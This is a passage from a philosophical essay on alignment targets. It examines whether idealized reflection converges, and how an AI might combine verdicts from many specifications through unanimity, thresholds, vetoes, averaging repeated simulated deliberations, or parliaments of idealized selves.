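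The essay also questions the historical record that Smith relied on. People with modern values will see a trend towards them as progress, and a different outcome to the Second World War or the Cold War might have led to a more authoritarian consensus. These points weaken the inference from history considerably, although they don't show that argument played no part in ending slavery.

Forethought compares reflection to a walk that is at least partly random. Two people who have each walked ten metres from the same spot must be close together, but after a hundred miles they could be very far apart. Humanity has done little moral reflection so far, so it is still near the start of the walk. How well the comparison works depends on whether anything pulls the walkers back towards a common point. If they take independent random steps of one metre, the typical distance between them after n steps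 is √(2n) metres, or about 14 metres after 100 steps and 141 after 10,000. If each walker also returns a fifth of the way to a common point before every step, the typical distance never exceeds about 2.4 metres.

Correcting mistakes might provide such a pull. Forethought accepts that AI advisers could clear up many factual errors and obvious slips in reasoning, and that each person might run billions of simulated reflections, each covering millions of years. But it argues that much would remain unsettled. Two people who both became classical utilitarians, and so wanted to maximise total happiness, would still have to agree on which experiences are best, including kinds that nobody has yet had, and on which brains or machines produce them most efficiently. People would also have to choose how to reflect, including how far they are willing to move from their original views and how to weigh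 simplicity against intuition, the problem Carlsmith raises.

If there are objective moral truths, they could provide the missing reason for people's views to converge, and Forethought thinks convergence is more likely in that case. But people might find the truth alien and so not act on it, or they might prefer not to find out. If there are no such truths, a person's ideal will be closer to what she already wants, but there is less reason to expect it to match anyone else's.

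These arguments are strongest against the claim that reflection would produce very precise agreement. People could disagree about the best possible experience and still all conclude that cruelty is bad. Forethought assumes that most of the possible value of the future depends on getting many details right, so even small disagreements could lose much of that value. Some disagreements may also be large. A contributor to the *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse* contrasts people who want the future to stay recognisably human with people who hope for radically different successors. Both groups want to avoid catastrophe from advanced AI, but they might disagree profoundly about what should come next.

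### Formal models of reflective equilibrium

Computer models make it possible to test whether reflective equilibrium itself pulls people together. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, represent a topic as a fixed list of sentences with logical connections between them. A deliberator has a set of commitments, C, which are the sentences she accepts, and a theory, T, which is a set of principles from the same list. Her commitments may contain hidden contradictions, but her theory must be consistent. The model gives each combination a score:

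Z = α_A · account(C, T) + α_S · systematicity(T) + α_F · faithfulness(C, C₀).

Account measures how closely the theory's implications match the commitments. Systematicity is high when a few principles imply a lot, and faithfulness is high when she has kept most of her initial commitments, C₀. The three weights add up to 1. She first chooses the theory that scores best with her current commitments, then the commitments that score best with that theory, and repeats these steps until neither changes. Ties are broken at random. The process always stops, because there are finitely many combinations and the score never falls, but it need not stop in the same place every time.

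One example from Beisbart and colleagues has two rival principles, P and Q, and five judgments numbered 3 to 7. P implies 3, 4 and 5 and rules out 6, while Q implies 5, 6 and 7 and rules out 4. A deliberator who starts with 3, 4 and 5 ends up with P. If she also starts with Q, her starting set is contradictory, but reflection removes the contradiction and she still ends up with P. A deliberator who starts with all five judgments, however, could keep three of them under either principle. In the run they describe in detail, she first adopts Q together with judgment 3, then drops 3 because Q alone is simpler, and stops there. If the first random choice had gone the other way, she could have ended with P. Replacing judgment 6 with its negation at the start breaks the tie in favour of P.

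Beisbart and colleagues also ran 500 simulations with random starting commitments and 500 with random weights. The process reached the best available score in 95 percent of the first group and 88 percent of the second. These figures show that the step-by-step method is good at finding the best equilibrium for a given start and set of weights, but different starts could still lead to different equilibria, because faithfulness makes the score depend on the start.

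The weights are design parameters too, and raising the weight on faithfulness makes the method more conservative. Beisbart and colleagues leave open whether the method, the topic or the deliberator should determine the weights. They prove that if several sets of weights give the same best equilibria from the same start, so does every mixture of those sets. A designer can therefore test a few extreme settings and, if they give the same best equilibria, conclude that all the settings between them do too.

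Later simulations with the same model measured agreement directly. They used 13,000 randomly generated sets of logical connections among seven sentences, with two random starts for each set. Of the 26,000 starts, 13,621 reached at least one full equilibrium, which has the best possible score and a theory that implies all of the commitments and nothing else. About 77 percent of these starts led to only one full equilibrium, however ties were randomly broken. Different starts from the same set agreed much less often. In 2,444 pairs, each start led to exactly one full equilibrium, but both starts reached the same one in only 27 percent of these pairs.

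Reflection still brought the simulated deliberators closer together. The share of pairs with logically compatible commitments rose from 7 percent at the beginning to 31 percent at the end. Giving systematicity more weight increased the share of compatible results, presumably because few theories are both simple and rich in implications. The random walk lacked this kind of pull toward agreement, but the pull comes from a preference for simple theories that a subjectivist may not share.

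A further test tried all 2,186 possible starts on each of 30 sets of logical connections. Typically, about 870 starts reached a full equilibrium, and they led to only 22 different ones. So the charge that reflective equilibrium can justify any combination of views is false in this model. Yet in all 30 cases, every sentence on the list was accepted in some equilibrium and rejected in another, so reflection settled none of them for everybody. Real people probably start with more in common than random sets of commitments do, which should help them converge. But real topics involve many more than seven sentences, which leaves more room for ties.

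*Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter 2023) found less agreement in a model where deliberators consider cases one at a time. Each case is a string of yes-or-no features, such as YYYN. A rule has a central case and a tolerance, the share of features that may differ from it. Some cases come with an intuition for or against. When an intuition conflicts with the rule, the deliberator can change the central case, change the tolerance, suppress the intuition or postpone the case.

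Suppose her central case is YYYN, with one difference allowed, and she meets NYYY, which she feels she should accept even though it differs in two places. She can accept it by moving the central case to either NYYN or YYYY, which are equally small changes. But if the next case is NNYN and she has no intuition about it, she will accept it if she moved to NYYN and reject it if she moved to YYYY. The model doesn't let her reverse that decision, so the decision limits every later change to her rule.

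In Baumgaertner and Lassiter's simulations, ten deliberators who started with different rules ended with close to ten different equilibria on average. They agreed more when they all started with the same rule, but they then diverged more if they had more intuitions, because each conflict gave them another choice to make. They came close to full agreement only when they also considered the cases in the same order, ranked the features in the same way, had equally many intuitions and tended to resolve conflicts in the same way. Baumgaertner and Lassiter think real people are very unlikely to share so much, and even in their model, sharing all of this did not guarantee agreement.

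The model probably exaggerates the problem. Baumgaertner and Lassiter made decisions permanent to guarantee that each deliberator reaches an equilibrium. This also makes early differences permanent, although reflective equilibrium is supposed to let people revise their judgments. They also count two rules as different equilibria even if the rules disagree about only a few cases. Experiments would be needed to show how much the order of cases affects real people.

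The simulated deliberators in these models never talk to each other. Baumgaertner and Lassiter expect communication to help, and compare it to how courts follow earlier decisions. A related paper, *Precedent and rest stop convergence in reflective equilibrium*, models a group of people who start with identical commitments and look for a rule that captures them. Without precedent, they all find the same rule only on implausible assumptions that leave nothing to chance. Precedent could make agreement easier, but it could also give the first person to decide a lasting influence. If a strict judge happens to hear the first case, later judges may all agree on a strict rule, just as B ended up much closer to A's starting view than to his own.

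## The view that only shared verdicts should count

Someone who doubts that reflection would converge on everything can still use the verdicts on which it does. Susan's informed selves disagree about medicine, but they all tell her not to drink the bleach. A designer could act on a verdict only if every acceptable specification leads to it, and otherwise leave the matter alone. If any acceptable specification is right, a verdict that they all return is right too, so the designer doesn't have to pick one and defend it against equally good rivals.

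### Spread, muddle and distance

The word "coherent" in coherent extrapolated volition refers to a rule of this kind. Yudkowsky described three quantities that should make an AI more reluctant to act on a person's extrapolated wishes, but he called them ad hoc and expected to replace them with something more principled.

Spread is unpredictability. An AI might predict that you will want a banana tomorrow, or that you won't, or it might give only a 30 percent chance because the answer depends on quantum randomness, facts it lacks or an impossibly long calculation. Spread includes run-to-run variance and sensitive dependence as well as ignorance. Extrapolating further can reduce spread. For example, someone torn between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if she became a nicer person.

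Muddle is self-contradiction. For example, you wouldn't want a banana tomorrow if you got one, but you would complain if you didn't. Better prediction doesn't help, because even an AI that predicted your reactions exactly might have no way to satisfy you.

Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the present person. At a short distance, she would readily agree once she heard the explanation. At a medium distance, she would need a long education before the wish seemed obvious, and at a long distance she would find it incomprehensible. Carlsmith's galaxy-sized self, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light, is at a very long distance, even if his wishes are predictable.

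Wishes cohere, in Yudkowsky's sense, when many people strongly agree, with little spread or muddle, and few strongly object. He wants objections to count for more than support, and he wants spread, muddle and distance to weaken a "yes" faster than a "no". Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive could understand. He thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

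If spread and muddle grow too large, the AI must leave the problem open instead of guessing, and it calls a programmer, suspends itself or shuts down in a controlled way. But a population can be predictable even when its individual members aren't. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that is 99 percent confident that between 78 and 82 percent of people would agree to some proposal, even if it can't tell which people. This is plausible if chance affects each person separately, since the deviations then mostly cancel. They won't cancel if a single event, such as the publication of a persuasive book, would move everyone in the same direction.

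These rules cover disagreement between people and uncertainty about how each person would develop, but not the programmers' choice of how to define extrapolation. Yudkowsky was relaxed about that choice, as long as the result was a good place to live. A more cautious designer could also require agreement between definitions.

### Truth on every acceptable specification

Supervaluationists apply a similar idea to vague words such as "bald" and "tall". They hold that a vague statement is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making it precise, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. Kit Fine's *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975) gives a reason for calling the remaining statements neither true nor false. If a sentence is already true or false, making it more precise shouldn't change that. So a sentence that could become either true or false, depending on how we make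 it precise, must have been neither to begin with.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness illustrates this with Mr. Stoop, a borderline case of tallness. "Mr. Stoop is tall" is neither true nor false, but "Either Mr. Stoop is tall or he is not" is true, because one half of it is true wherever the cutoff for "tall" lies.

The same method can treat each acceptable specification as one way of making "good for Susan" precise. An option is good for her if it counts as good under every acceptable specification, bad for her if it counts as good under none, and indeterminate otherwise. Adler (2016), in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, asks whether idealized advisors might still rank options differently, in which case a theorist would have to combine their rankings. Supervaluation combines them very cautiously, keeping only what they share.

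Counting only shared verdicts can produce odd advice. Suppose half of the acceptable specifications tell Susan to leave medicine and teach, and the other half tell her to leave medicine and paint. On this view, she should leave, but there is nothing in particular she should do instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a parallel complaint about vagueness. Supervaluationists have to say that there is a last day of childhood, although no particular day is the last one. Susan's advice seems more useful than that, but she can't safely follow only the shared part. If she leaves medicine for something that no specification recommends, she may be worse off according to all of them than if she had stayed.

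Another objection is that a statement isn't true merely because it would be true however we settled its meaning. This objection matters to a constitutive theorist, who needs the verdict to make something good. It matters less to someone who treats the specifications as rival sources of evidence, because they all support the same action. They might still all share a mistake.

### Ten specifications and four questions

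Suppose an AI consults ten acceptable specifications on four yes-or-no questions. Unanimity requires all ten to yield the same answer to a question, while the other rule requires only eight.

| Question | Yes | No | Unanimity | 80 percent threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should the AI cure a painful childhood disease? | 10 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Should people stop keeping chimpanzees in cages? | 8 | 2 | No verdict | Yes |
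| Should people live for a thousand years? | 6 | 4 | No verdict | No verdict |
| Should contented machines replace humanity? | 1 | 9 | No verdict | No |

Requiring unanimity settles only the easiest question, whose answer most people already know. It doesn't even rule out replacing humanity, because one specification favours it. The threshold settles three questions, but with some risk of error. If exactly one of the ten specifications is right, and each is equally likely to be right, the verdict about chimpanzees has a 20 percent chance of being wrong.

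A threshold can also lead the AI to approve a set of actions that no single specification supports as a whole. Suppose there is money for four new hospitals, and five towns each want one. Under each of the ten specifications, four towns get a hospital and one doesn't, and each town misses out under two specifications. Every town then gets a hospital under eight specifications, so the AI approves all five hospitals but can pay for only four. Requiring unanimity avoids this as long as each specification is consistent, because the unanimous verdicts are all among the verdicts of any single specification.

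Nobody has a good reason to prefer a threshold of 80 percent to one of 85 percent, yet the higher threshold would remove the verdict about chimpanzees. Yudkowsky imagines an estimate of 78 to 82 percent, which would leave an AI with an 80 percent threshold unsure whether it could act at all. He treats agreement as a matter of degree, with more ambitious interventions needing more of it. This makes a sharp cutoff at 80 percent unnecessary, but someone still has to decide how much agreement each kind of intervention needs.

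### What to do when nothing is agreed

A result of "no verdict" leaves open what the AI should do. On the question about replacing humanity, it could refrain from replacing anyone but also refrain from stopping a group that tried. Or it could keep everything as it is and prevent the replacement as firmly as if all ten specifications had rejected it.

Williams (2017), in *Indeterminate Oughts*, examines a similar choice for people who face moral questions without a determinate answer. In his example, someone can take a bag of goods to an arts charity or a homeless charity, and there is no fact about which does more good. If she may do only what is truly permissible, she may do neither, but if she must avoid only what is truly impermissible, she may do either. Williams favours the more permissive rule here because she cannot follow the advice to do neither.

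But permitting everything in dispute has strange results. Suppose you have promised to bring a bird something blue, and you can bring a blue spoon or a greenish-blue fork. Bringing the fork would not clearly break the promise, so the permissive rule allows it, although you should obviously bring the spoon. Williams notes that degrees of truth handle this better. An option is then permissible to the degree given by the share of acceptable sharpenings of "blue" on which it is permissible, so the spoon ranks above the fork, and the fork above a red knife. A designer could likewise choose the option that the most specifications permit. The AI would then always have something to do, but it would no longer act only on shared verdicts.

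An AI that treated each disputed question separately could also do clear harm in two steps. It might replace a forest with a library, and later replace the library with a slightly smaller forest. If the specifications disagree about both exchanges, the permissive rule allows both, even though every specification may rank the smaller forest below the original. Williams would require someone who settles an indeterminate question to settle later cases in the same way. That requirement prevents the two-step harm but gives the first decision a lasting influence.

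The default can also decide who benefits from an agreement. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* reports an objection by Thomas Cederborg to a bargaining scheme whose default, if the participants fail to agree, is to make a randomly chosen participant dictator. Suppose 1 percent of the participants sincerely want to create hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. If a good future is worth 1 to the others and getting nothing is worth 0, the default is worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01 to them. They would do better to give the 1 percent the entire future in return for a promise not to create hell.

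Leaving things alone favours whoever benefits from present arrangements, so it isn't a neutral default. A reader commenting on the Arbital page imagines being a fair-minded dictator of the world. Some people would object if the dictator shared out all resources equally, and others would object if the dictator did nothing. Giving the choice back to the people it affects works better for private matters. Arbital considers someone who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. If what this person would want on reflection depends on how someone explains the inconsistency to them, a helper can let them choose and make sure the pizza isn't poisonous. But people can't each choose separately whether humanity should be replaced.

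Yudkowsky noticed a related problem with his own rules before he finished the essay. If changing the procedure requires very wide agreement, the programmers' first attempt becomes hard to replace, even if most people would prefer something else. He therefore suggested that a strong enough majority might be able to rewrite the procedure completely. He kept the strict rules only as possible features of a world that people might choose to live in.

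### Which specifications get a say

Adding a specification can break a unanimous verdict but can never create one. If each specification independently has a 1 percent chance of dissenting on a question, ten will all agree about 90 percent of the time, and 625 will all agree only about 0.2 percent of the time (0.99⁶²⁵ ≈ 0.002). Real specifications have a lot in common, so their dissents won't be independent, and unanimity should survive more often than this. Even so, a designer who includes more specifications to be thorough will get fewer answers.

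Under a threshold rule, adding one eccentric specification may not change the result, but adding duplicates can. In the example, six of the ten specifications favour living for a thousand years. If the designer adds ten trivial variants of those six, the count becomes 16 out of 20, and the proposal passes. Avoiding this requires some way of weighting similar specifications, which a unanimity rule doesn't need because duplicates don't affect whether all the specifications agree.

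*Too many cooks* (Horne 2022) describes a case in which including one idealized self can change the verdict. Greenie wants health, happiness, good relationships and, very strongly, to protect the environment. One of her idealized selves might be a marine biologist and another a banker who invests in green technology. A third might be a contented eco-terrorist, because making her desires informed and coherent doesn't rule out violence. If this self is counted, Greenie's selves don't unanimously reject blowing up power stations. A designer can exclude the terrorist for reaching an abhorrent conclusion, but then the designer's own morality decides the verdict. A fault in how this self came to her views would be a better reason to exclude her, but there may not be one.

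Agreement also means little if every specification leaves out the people who would object. Yudkowsky worries that most people might turn out to be selfish even after extrapolation. They could then let anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them, since the voters themselves wouldn't be harmed. Every specification could return that verdict if none included the victims.

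A designer also should not keep changing the specifications until they agree. Yudkowsky would allow a small search for a definition that yields coherent wishes, such as trying two orders of evaluation and varying how far to extrapolate. Arbital warns that a definition that succeeded after a dozen attempts would probably be the first one whose remaining flaws were hidden. If each bad definition has a 10 percent chance of looking coherent, someone who tries three has a 27 percent chance of finding one that does, and someone who tries twelve has a 72 percent chance.

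### The case for a veto

Shared verdicts may still be enough to prevent disasters. Arbital contrasts being turned into paperclips, which nearly everyone would reject on reflection, with pizza toppings, on which people would still differ. An AI should prevent the paperclip outcome and leave people to choose their own toppings. If a method of extrapolating people's wishes found no agreement even about the paperclips, Arbital would take this as a sign that the method was silly. That seems right, although a designer who reasons this way is relying on a moral judgment made before the deliberation.

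A veto is less valuable if Forethought is right that most of the future's possible value depends on details people would disagree about. But people have to survive to go on arguing about those details. Shared verdicts could also correct present opinion. Yudkowsky hopes that extrapolation would expose practices that seem as harmless to us as slavery once seemed to many people, perhaps including keeping chimpanzees in cages.

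For this purpose the AI doesn't need unanimity. In the example, nine of the ten specifications reject replacing humanity, and a designer could let far fewer than nine block something so drastic and irreversible. Similarly, according to Arbital, a small group that strongly opposed cruelty to animals could probably prevent it, since most people would gain little from the cruelty. But if any three specifications can block an option, three might forbid releasing a risky vaccine while three others forbid withholding it, and the AI would again have no permitted option.

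A veto therefore needs an acceptable fallback for when everything else is blocked. Arbital suggests letting the people who built the AI first reject the result based on all of humanity, then reject a modified version that excludes anyone who would disregard others if given power. If both fail, the AI shuts down safely. Shutting down keeps humanity's options open only if nothing else, such as another developer's less cautious AI, is about to close them.

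## Averaging many runs of the same procedure

Requiring agreement leaves many questions unanswered, partly because some disagreement is due to chance. Suppose Susan's advisor tells her to stay in medicine on one run and to leave on the next, because a random number generator put the essays in a different order. The designer can repeat the procedure many times, with a new order, seed and draw of participants each time, and combine the verdicts instead of treating them as coming from rival advisors. To do this, the designer has to know where chance enters the procedure and be able to vary those parts.

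### Proposals to repeat a simulated deliberation

Repetition is rarely practical with real people. A "mini-public", a small group of randomly chosen citizens who study and discuss a question, costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to AI researcher Jan Leike's *A proposal for importing society's values* (2023). Leike proposes recording such discussions, training a language model to imitate the participants, and simulating discussions of new questions. Leike estimated at the time that simulating a discussion lasting tens of hours would cost one dollar. Leike would rerun the simulation with participants from other backgrounds to see how much the result changes. This measures the variation, but a designer still needs a rule for combining the results.

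*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that uses many simulated juries to decide whether online comments are toxic. Its model predicts how each of 17,280 people would rate a comment. The user specifies a jury, such as six women and six men, and the program fills the seats at random with simulated people who fit. It takes the jury's mean rating, repeats this with many new juries, and returns the median of their means. If five juries give a comment mean ratings of 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.5 and 3.9, the median is 1.4, while the mean is 1.86 because of the one high rating. The program also reports how the juries split, for example that 85 percent found the comment toxic. The simulated jurors never talk to each other, but a designer could use the same method with juries that do.

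QACI, short for question-answer counterfactual interval, is a more ambitious proposal that only partly fits this description. A user receives a computer file containing a question, thinks for a set time and writes an answer. An AI then works out what the user would have answered if the file had contained a different question, such as how to score the AI's possible actions. In Leake and Persson's *formalizing the qaci alignment formal goal*, the AI is uncertain where in the world the file and the answer are, so it gives a weight to each hypothesis about their location. Each hypothesis yields scoring functions that rate every action from 0 to 1, and the AI takes their weighted average. Leake and Persson also consider replacing the average with a bargaining rule, to make it harder for the functions to threaten each other.

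The average in QACI therefore covers the AI's uncertainty about where the deliberation is, and the weights depend partly on how simple each hypothesis is. They aren't the frequencies of verdicts over repeated runs. *A rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* comes closer to averaging out noise. Most attempts to extract an answer would return garbage, but the hope is that the successful ones would outweigh them. This could work even if successes were rare, provided they agreed and the failures were scattered. Supporters have also suggested giving a thousand simulated copies of the user slightly different versions of each question, so that an accident affecting one copy couldn't decide the outcome.

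### What to combine

Suppose each run estimates what percentage of her working time Susan should give to medicine. Half of the runs return 0 and half return 100, so the mean is 50, which no run returned. More runs only make the estimate of the mean more precise. The standard deviation of the verdicts is 50 points, so the standard error of the mean is 50/√n, or 5 points after 100 runs and half a point after 10,000.

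Whether 50 is a sensible answer depends on what the verdicts are for. If they are evidence about a correct percentage, and a mistake gets worse with the square of its size, 50 is the safest guess. If the truth is equally likely to be 0 or 100, guessing 50 always gives a squared error of 2,500, while guessing either extreme gives 5,000 on average. But if every wrong answer is equally bad, 50 is the only one of the three guesses that is sure to be wrong. A constitutive theorist also has to explain why the average of several considered opinions should count as a considered opinion.

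The rules differ more visibly when the runs split unevenly. In the table, 60 of 100 runs favour full-time medicine and 40 favour leaving it completely.

| What the designer combines | What each run must supply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Majority verdict | One choice | Full-time |
| Mean | A percentage | 60 percent of her time |
| Median | A percentage | Full-time |
| Ranking | An order of all the options | Depends on where the runs rank part-time work |
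| Utility function | A score for every option | Depends on how the runs score part-time work |
| Lottery | One choice | Full-time with probability 0.6, leaving with probability 0.4 |

Averaging utility functions allows a compromise without assuming that it is a good one. Suppose every run gives its favourite option a score of 1, its least favourite 0, and half-time work 0.8. The averages are 0.6 for full-time medicine, 0.4 for leaving and 0.8 for half-time work, so half-time work wins, although no run put it first. If every run had scored half-time work at 0.3, full-time medicine would have won. The mean of the percentages is the same in both cases.

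The weakness of averaging utility functions is that the result depends on their scale. Multiplying all of a run's scores by ten doesn't change its advice, but it gives that run ten times as much influence on the average. With scores from 0 to 10 in the 40 runs that favour leaving, and from 0 to 1 in the rest, leaving would average 4 and full-time medicine 0.6. Leake and Persson's limits of 0 and 1 prevent this, but a mild preference may still span the whole range in one run while a strong preference spans a small part of it in another. Rankings avoid the problem of scale by discarding the strength of preferences, but with three or more options, majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

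A lottery weighted by the observed frequencies is no more accurate than running the procedure once, because it amounts to picking one of the 100 runs at random. It gives each verdict a chance in proportion to its support, which may matter to someone who cares about fairness, but Susan's career still depends on luck as much as before.

### How many runs it takes

A designer who wants the majority verdict has to run the procedure often enough to find out which verdict is commoner. If the commoner of two verdicts appears with probability p, the number of independent runs that will put it ahead with 95 percent confidence is roughly

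n ≈ 1.645² · p(1 − p) / (p − 0.5)².

| Probability of the commoner verdict | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 15 |
| 0.60 | 65 |
| 0.55 | 270 |
| 0.51 | 6,800 |

The number of runs needed grows so quickly because it is inversely proportional to the square of the frequency's distance from one half. Simulation may make 6,800 runs feasible, but they show only that one verdict is very slightly more common than the other. If 51 percent of runs end in the verdict that Susan should give up her career, that result gives her little reason to do so. The frequency is more useful to her than the majority verdict alone, since it shows whether the decision was close.

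The designer should also fix the number of runs in advance. Even if two verdicts are equally likely on each run, there is a 75 percent chance that a given one will be ahead at some point during the first nine runs, so someone who stops as soon as her favourite leads will usually get the result she wanted.

Repeated runs can agree on totals across a set of questions but disagree on individual questions. *CyberJurors* (2026), a paper on simulated juries for disputes between online buyers and sellers, reports running each method five times on the same 100 cases. Cochran's Q test showed no significant differences between the runs, but it compares only their totals. If a jury found for the buyer in only the first 50 cases in one run and only the last 50 in another, the totals would match even though every verdict had changed.

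The calculations so far assume independent runs. Runs can share influences, such as the same language model or the same introductory essay, which push all of them in one direction. If the verdicts of any two runs have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the mean of n runs is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be with independent runs. The effective number of runs is therefore

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

At ρ = 0.1, 100 runs are equivalent to 100/10.9, or about nine, independent runs. A thousand are equivalent to 9.9, and no number of runs is equivalent to more than ten, because the formula approaches 1/ρ as the number of runs grows. On this measure, getting the equivalent of 65 independent runs requires ρ below about 0.015.

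The right value of ρ depends on what the designer wants to learn. If each run draws its own seed, order and participants, 65 runs give 65 independent samples of what this specification returns. But the runs aren't independent evidence about what is good for Susan, because a mistake in the underlying model affects them all.

Adding members to a committee of language models can do little to improve its score. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), models look for faulty steps in written reasoning, first separately and then together. When a jury of the strongest models was cut from five members to two, its score stayed between 84.4 and 84.7 because one model, GPT-5.4, determined the verdict regardless of the other members. Cutting a jury of smaller models to two members lowered its score from 80.8 to 73.5, so the additional members did help in that case.

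### Voting compared with further discussion

A designer with a fixed amount of computing power can run many separate deliberations or let the participants in one deliberation talk for longer. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared these options on questions with known answers. Five copies of a language model first answered each question separately. In the voting condition, the most common answer won. In the debate conditions, each copy saw answers from the others and answered again, for two, three or five rounds, before a final vote.

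A single copy of Qwen2.5-7B was right 72.1 percent of the time on average across seven benchmarks. Voting without discussion raised this to 76.9 percent, while the best form of debate reached 73.8. For Llama 3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0 percent for a single copy, 72.4 for voting and 69.9 for the best form of debate. Longer debates often did worse than shorter ones. Choi and colleagues also tried a larger model, with 32 billion parameters, on two benchmarks, and it did about equally well with voting and with the best debates.

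Discussion did help on some questions. With Qwen, all three forms of debate beat voting by one or two points on professional medicine. When the copies had different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, two of the forms kept a lead of that size and the third fell behind voting. The task closest to a question of value was to match human judgments about which of two replies is better. Some debates beat voting by a few points on this task, but every method scored between 44 and 54 percent with both models. These models are all small by present standards, so the exact figures are weak evidence of how the best current ones would perform.

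Choi and colleagues explain the results with a mathematical model of debate. Each copy has a positive weight for every possible answer, and the probability that it gives an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. After each round, it adds one to an answer's weight for every copy that gave it. Suppose all five copies start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so each is right with probability 0.6. If each copy sees all five answers, including its own, it can expect three of them to be right. Its expected belief in the right answer after the round is

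(3 + 5 × 0.6) / (5 + 5) = 0.6.

If all five answer correctly, the belief rises to 0.8, and if only one does, it falls to 0.4. But the average over all possible rounds is still 0.6. A martingale is a process whose expected next value always equals its present value. The proof requires each copy's belief to equal the average belief of the copies it observes, which holds here because they all start alike and see the same answers. In the experiments, the average accuracy of the five copies stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the theory predicts.

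Debate can nevertheless make the final vote worse, because it makes the voters more alike. Five independent voters who are each right with probability 0.6 produce a correct majority with probability 0.68. If they talk until they all agree, and their average accuracy stays at 0.6, the unanimous verdict is right with probability only 0.6. Sometimes discussion seems to do more harm than this. On arithmetic, Qwen's accuracy was 81 percent for a single copy and 99 percent with voting, but 67 percent after three rounds in which every copy saw all the others' answers. If the debate were a martingale, accuracy would not be expected to fall below that of a single copy.

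The main reason for caution about the theorem is that it treats answers as bare votes. If one participant has a good argument and the others can recognise it, beliefs should move towards the truth on average, and the martingale no longer applies. Choi and colleagues tested an artificial version of this by preventing copies from abandoning a right answer once they had given it. Accuracy on formal logic after five rounds rose from 50 to 68 percent. This required an answer key, and nobody has one for Susan's career. Two methods that need no key nudge copies towards the previous round's majority. They raised Qwen's average after five rounds from about 71 percent to between 75 and 76, which was still slightly below voting without discussion.

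These results favour keeping runs of an idealized deliberation separate until the final vote. Participants within a run can still discuss arguments, and may need to in order to understand the question. But if they could read the verdicts of earlier runs, the runs would lose much of the independence that makes repetition useful.

### Bias, reading lists and the choice of participants

Voting makes the commonest verdict win more reliably, whether or not it is right. Choi and colleagues prove that, with K possible answers and a margin of Δ between the probability of the right answer and that of its nearest rival, a vote among N independent copies is right with probability at least

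1 − exp(−N(Δ/√K − 1/√N)²), provided that N > K/Δ².

This holds even if the right answer gets well under half the votes. The guarantee is conservative, since for a 60–40 split it requires about 370 runs for 95 percent success, compared with the earlier estimate of 65. But the theorem assumes that the right answer is the most likely one. If there are two possible answers and each run is right only 40 percent of the time, a vote among 65 runs is wrong about 95 percent of the time, which is worse than a single run.

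For numerical verdicts, the average squared error of the mean of n independent runs is

bias² + variance/n.

Suppose the right number is 50, but a specification's runs average 70, with a standard deviation of 20. The average squared error of one run is 800, of which 400 comes from bias and 400 from variation between runs. Averaging 100 runs reduces the variation part to 4 and the total to 404, but more runs can't bring the total below 400. Gordon and colleagues accept a similar limit for the median of their juries. The median is reliable if the model misjudges a few jurors, but less reliable if an error affects most of them.

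Shuffling the essays likewise removes the effect of any one order but doesn't settle which essays belong on the list. In the earlier example, essay A pulls a reader halfway to 0 and essay B pulls her halfway to 100. If she starts at 50, the mean over the two orders is also 50. If the designer adds another essay with the same effect as B, the mean over all orders rises to about 65. Two designers who both shuffle can therefore get reliably different verdicts from different reading lists.

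Averaging also doesn't show which mix of participants to use. When Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to choose the makeup of juries, the moderators gave far more seats to non-white and non-binary people than a standard dataset implicitly does. Their choices changed 14 percent of the classifications. Redrawing jurors many times within either composition would only reduce the effect of chance on each result.

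## Combining different specifications and idealized selves

Running one specification many times shows how often it leads to each verdict, because the specification sets the probabilities of its random steps. If it shuffles ten essays, for example, every order is equally likely. But nothing sets the probability of starting Susan's advisor from her outlook at 20 rather than at 50, or of having doctors rather than artists discuss her case. A designer who wants to combine such specifications has to choose how much weight to give each one and what rule to use to turn their verdicts into a single answer.

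### A parliament of one person's selves

Muehlhauser and Williamson suggest using a parliament. An AI simulates many versions of Susan, extrapolated from different ages and along different paths through life. Some of them join the parliament, where they trade votes and vote on what to recommend.

Muehlhauser and Williamson argue that this model answers three of Sobel's four objections to ideal advisors. Susan no longer has too many voices, because voting and trading combine them. The two objections to the amnesia model don't arise, because no advisor has to live many lives, forget them and then remember them all. Muehlhauser and Williamson concede that the members might still judge the actual Susan better off dead.

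The parliament only partly solves the problem of too many voices, because the result depends on who the members are. Suppose the versions of Susan extrapolated from before she turned 30 advise her to leave medicine, and the later ones advise her to stay. With one member for each year from 18 to 50, staying wins by 21 votes to 12. If the designer starts at age 5 instead, leaving wins by 25 to 21. Muehlhauser and Williamson similarly worry that if most of Susan's possible lives would drive her insane, choosing members at random could lead to "a vote by the mad".

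One drawback of giving up the amnesia model is that no member has lived all the lives, so each may misjudge the ones she hasn't lived. Muehlhauser and Williamson think this might be fatal to a definition of what is valuable for Susan, but not necessarily to an estimate of it.

### Why the delegates bargain

*Moral uncertainty* (Bostrom, 2009) proposes a parliament for people who are unsure which moral theory is right, an idea Bostrom was developing with the philosopher Toby Ord. Each theory sends delegates in proportion to the person's confidence in it. Delegates could represent specifications instead. A designer who treats verdicts as evidence can assign delegates according to how reliable each specification seems, but a constitutive theorist needs some other basis.

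Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, favour proportional chances voting. Delegates negotiate and then cast one vote each, and an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.

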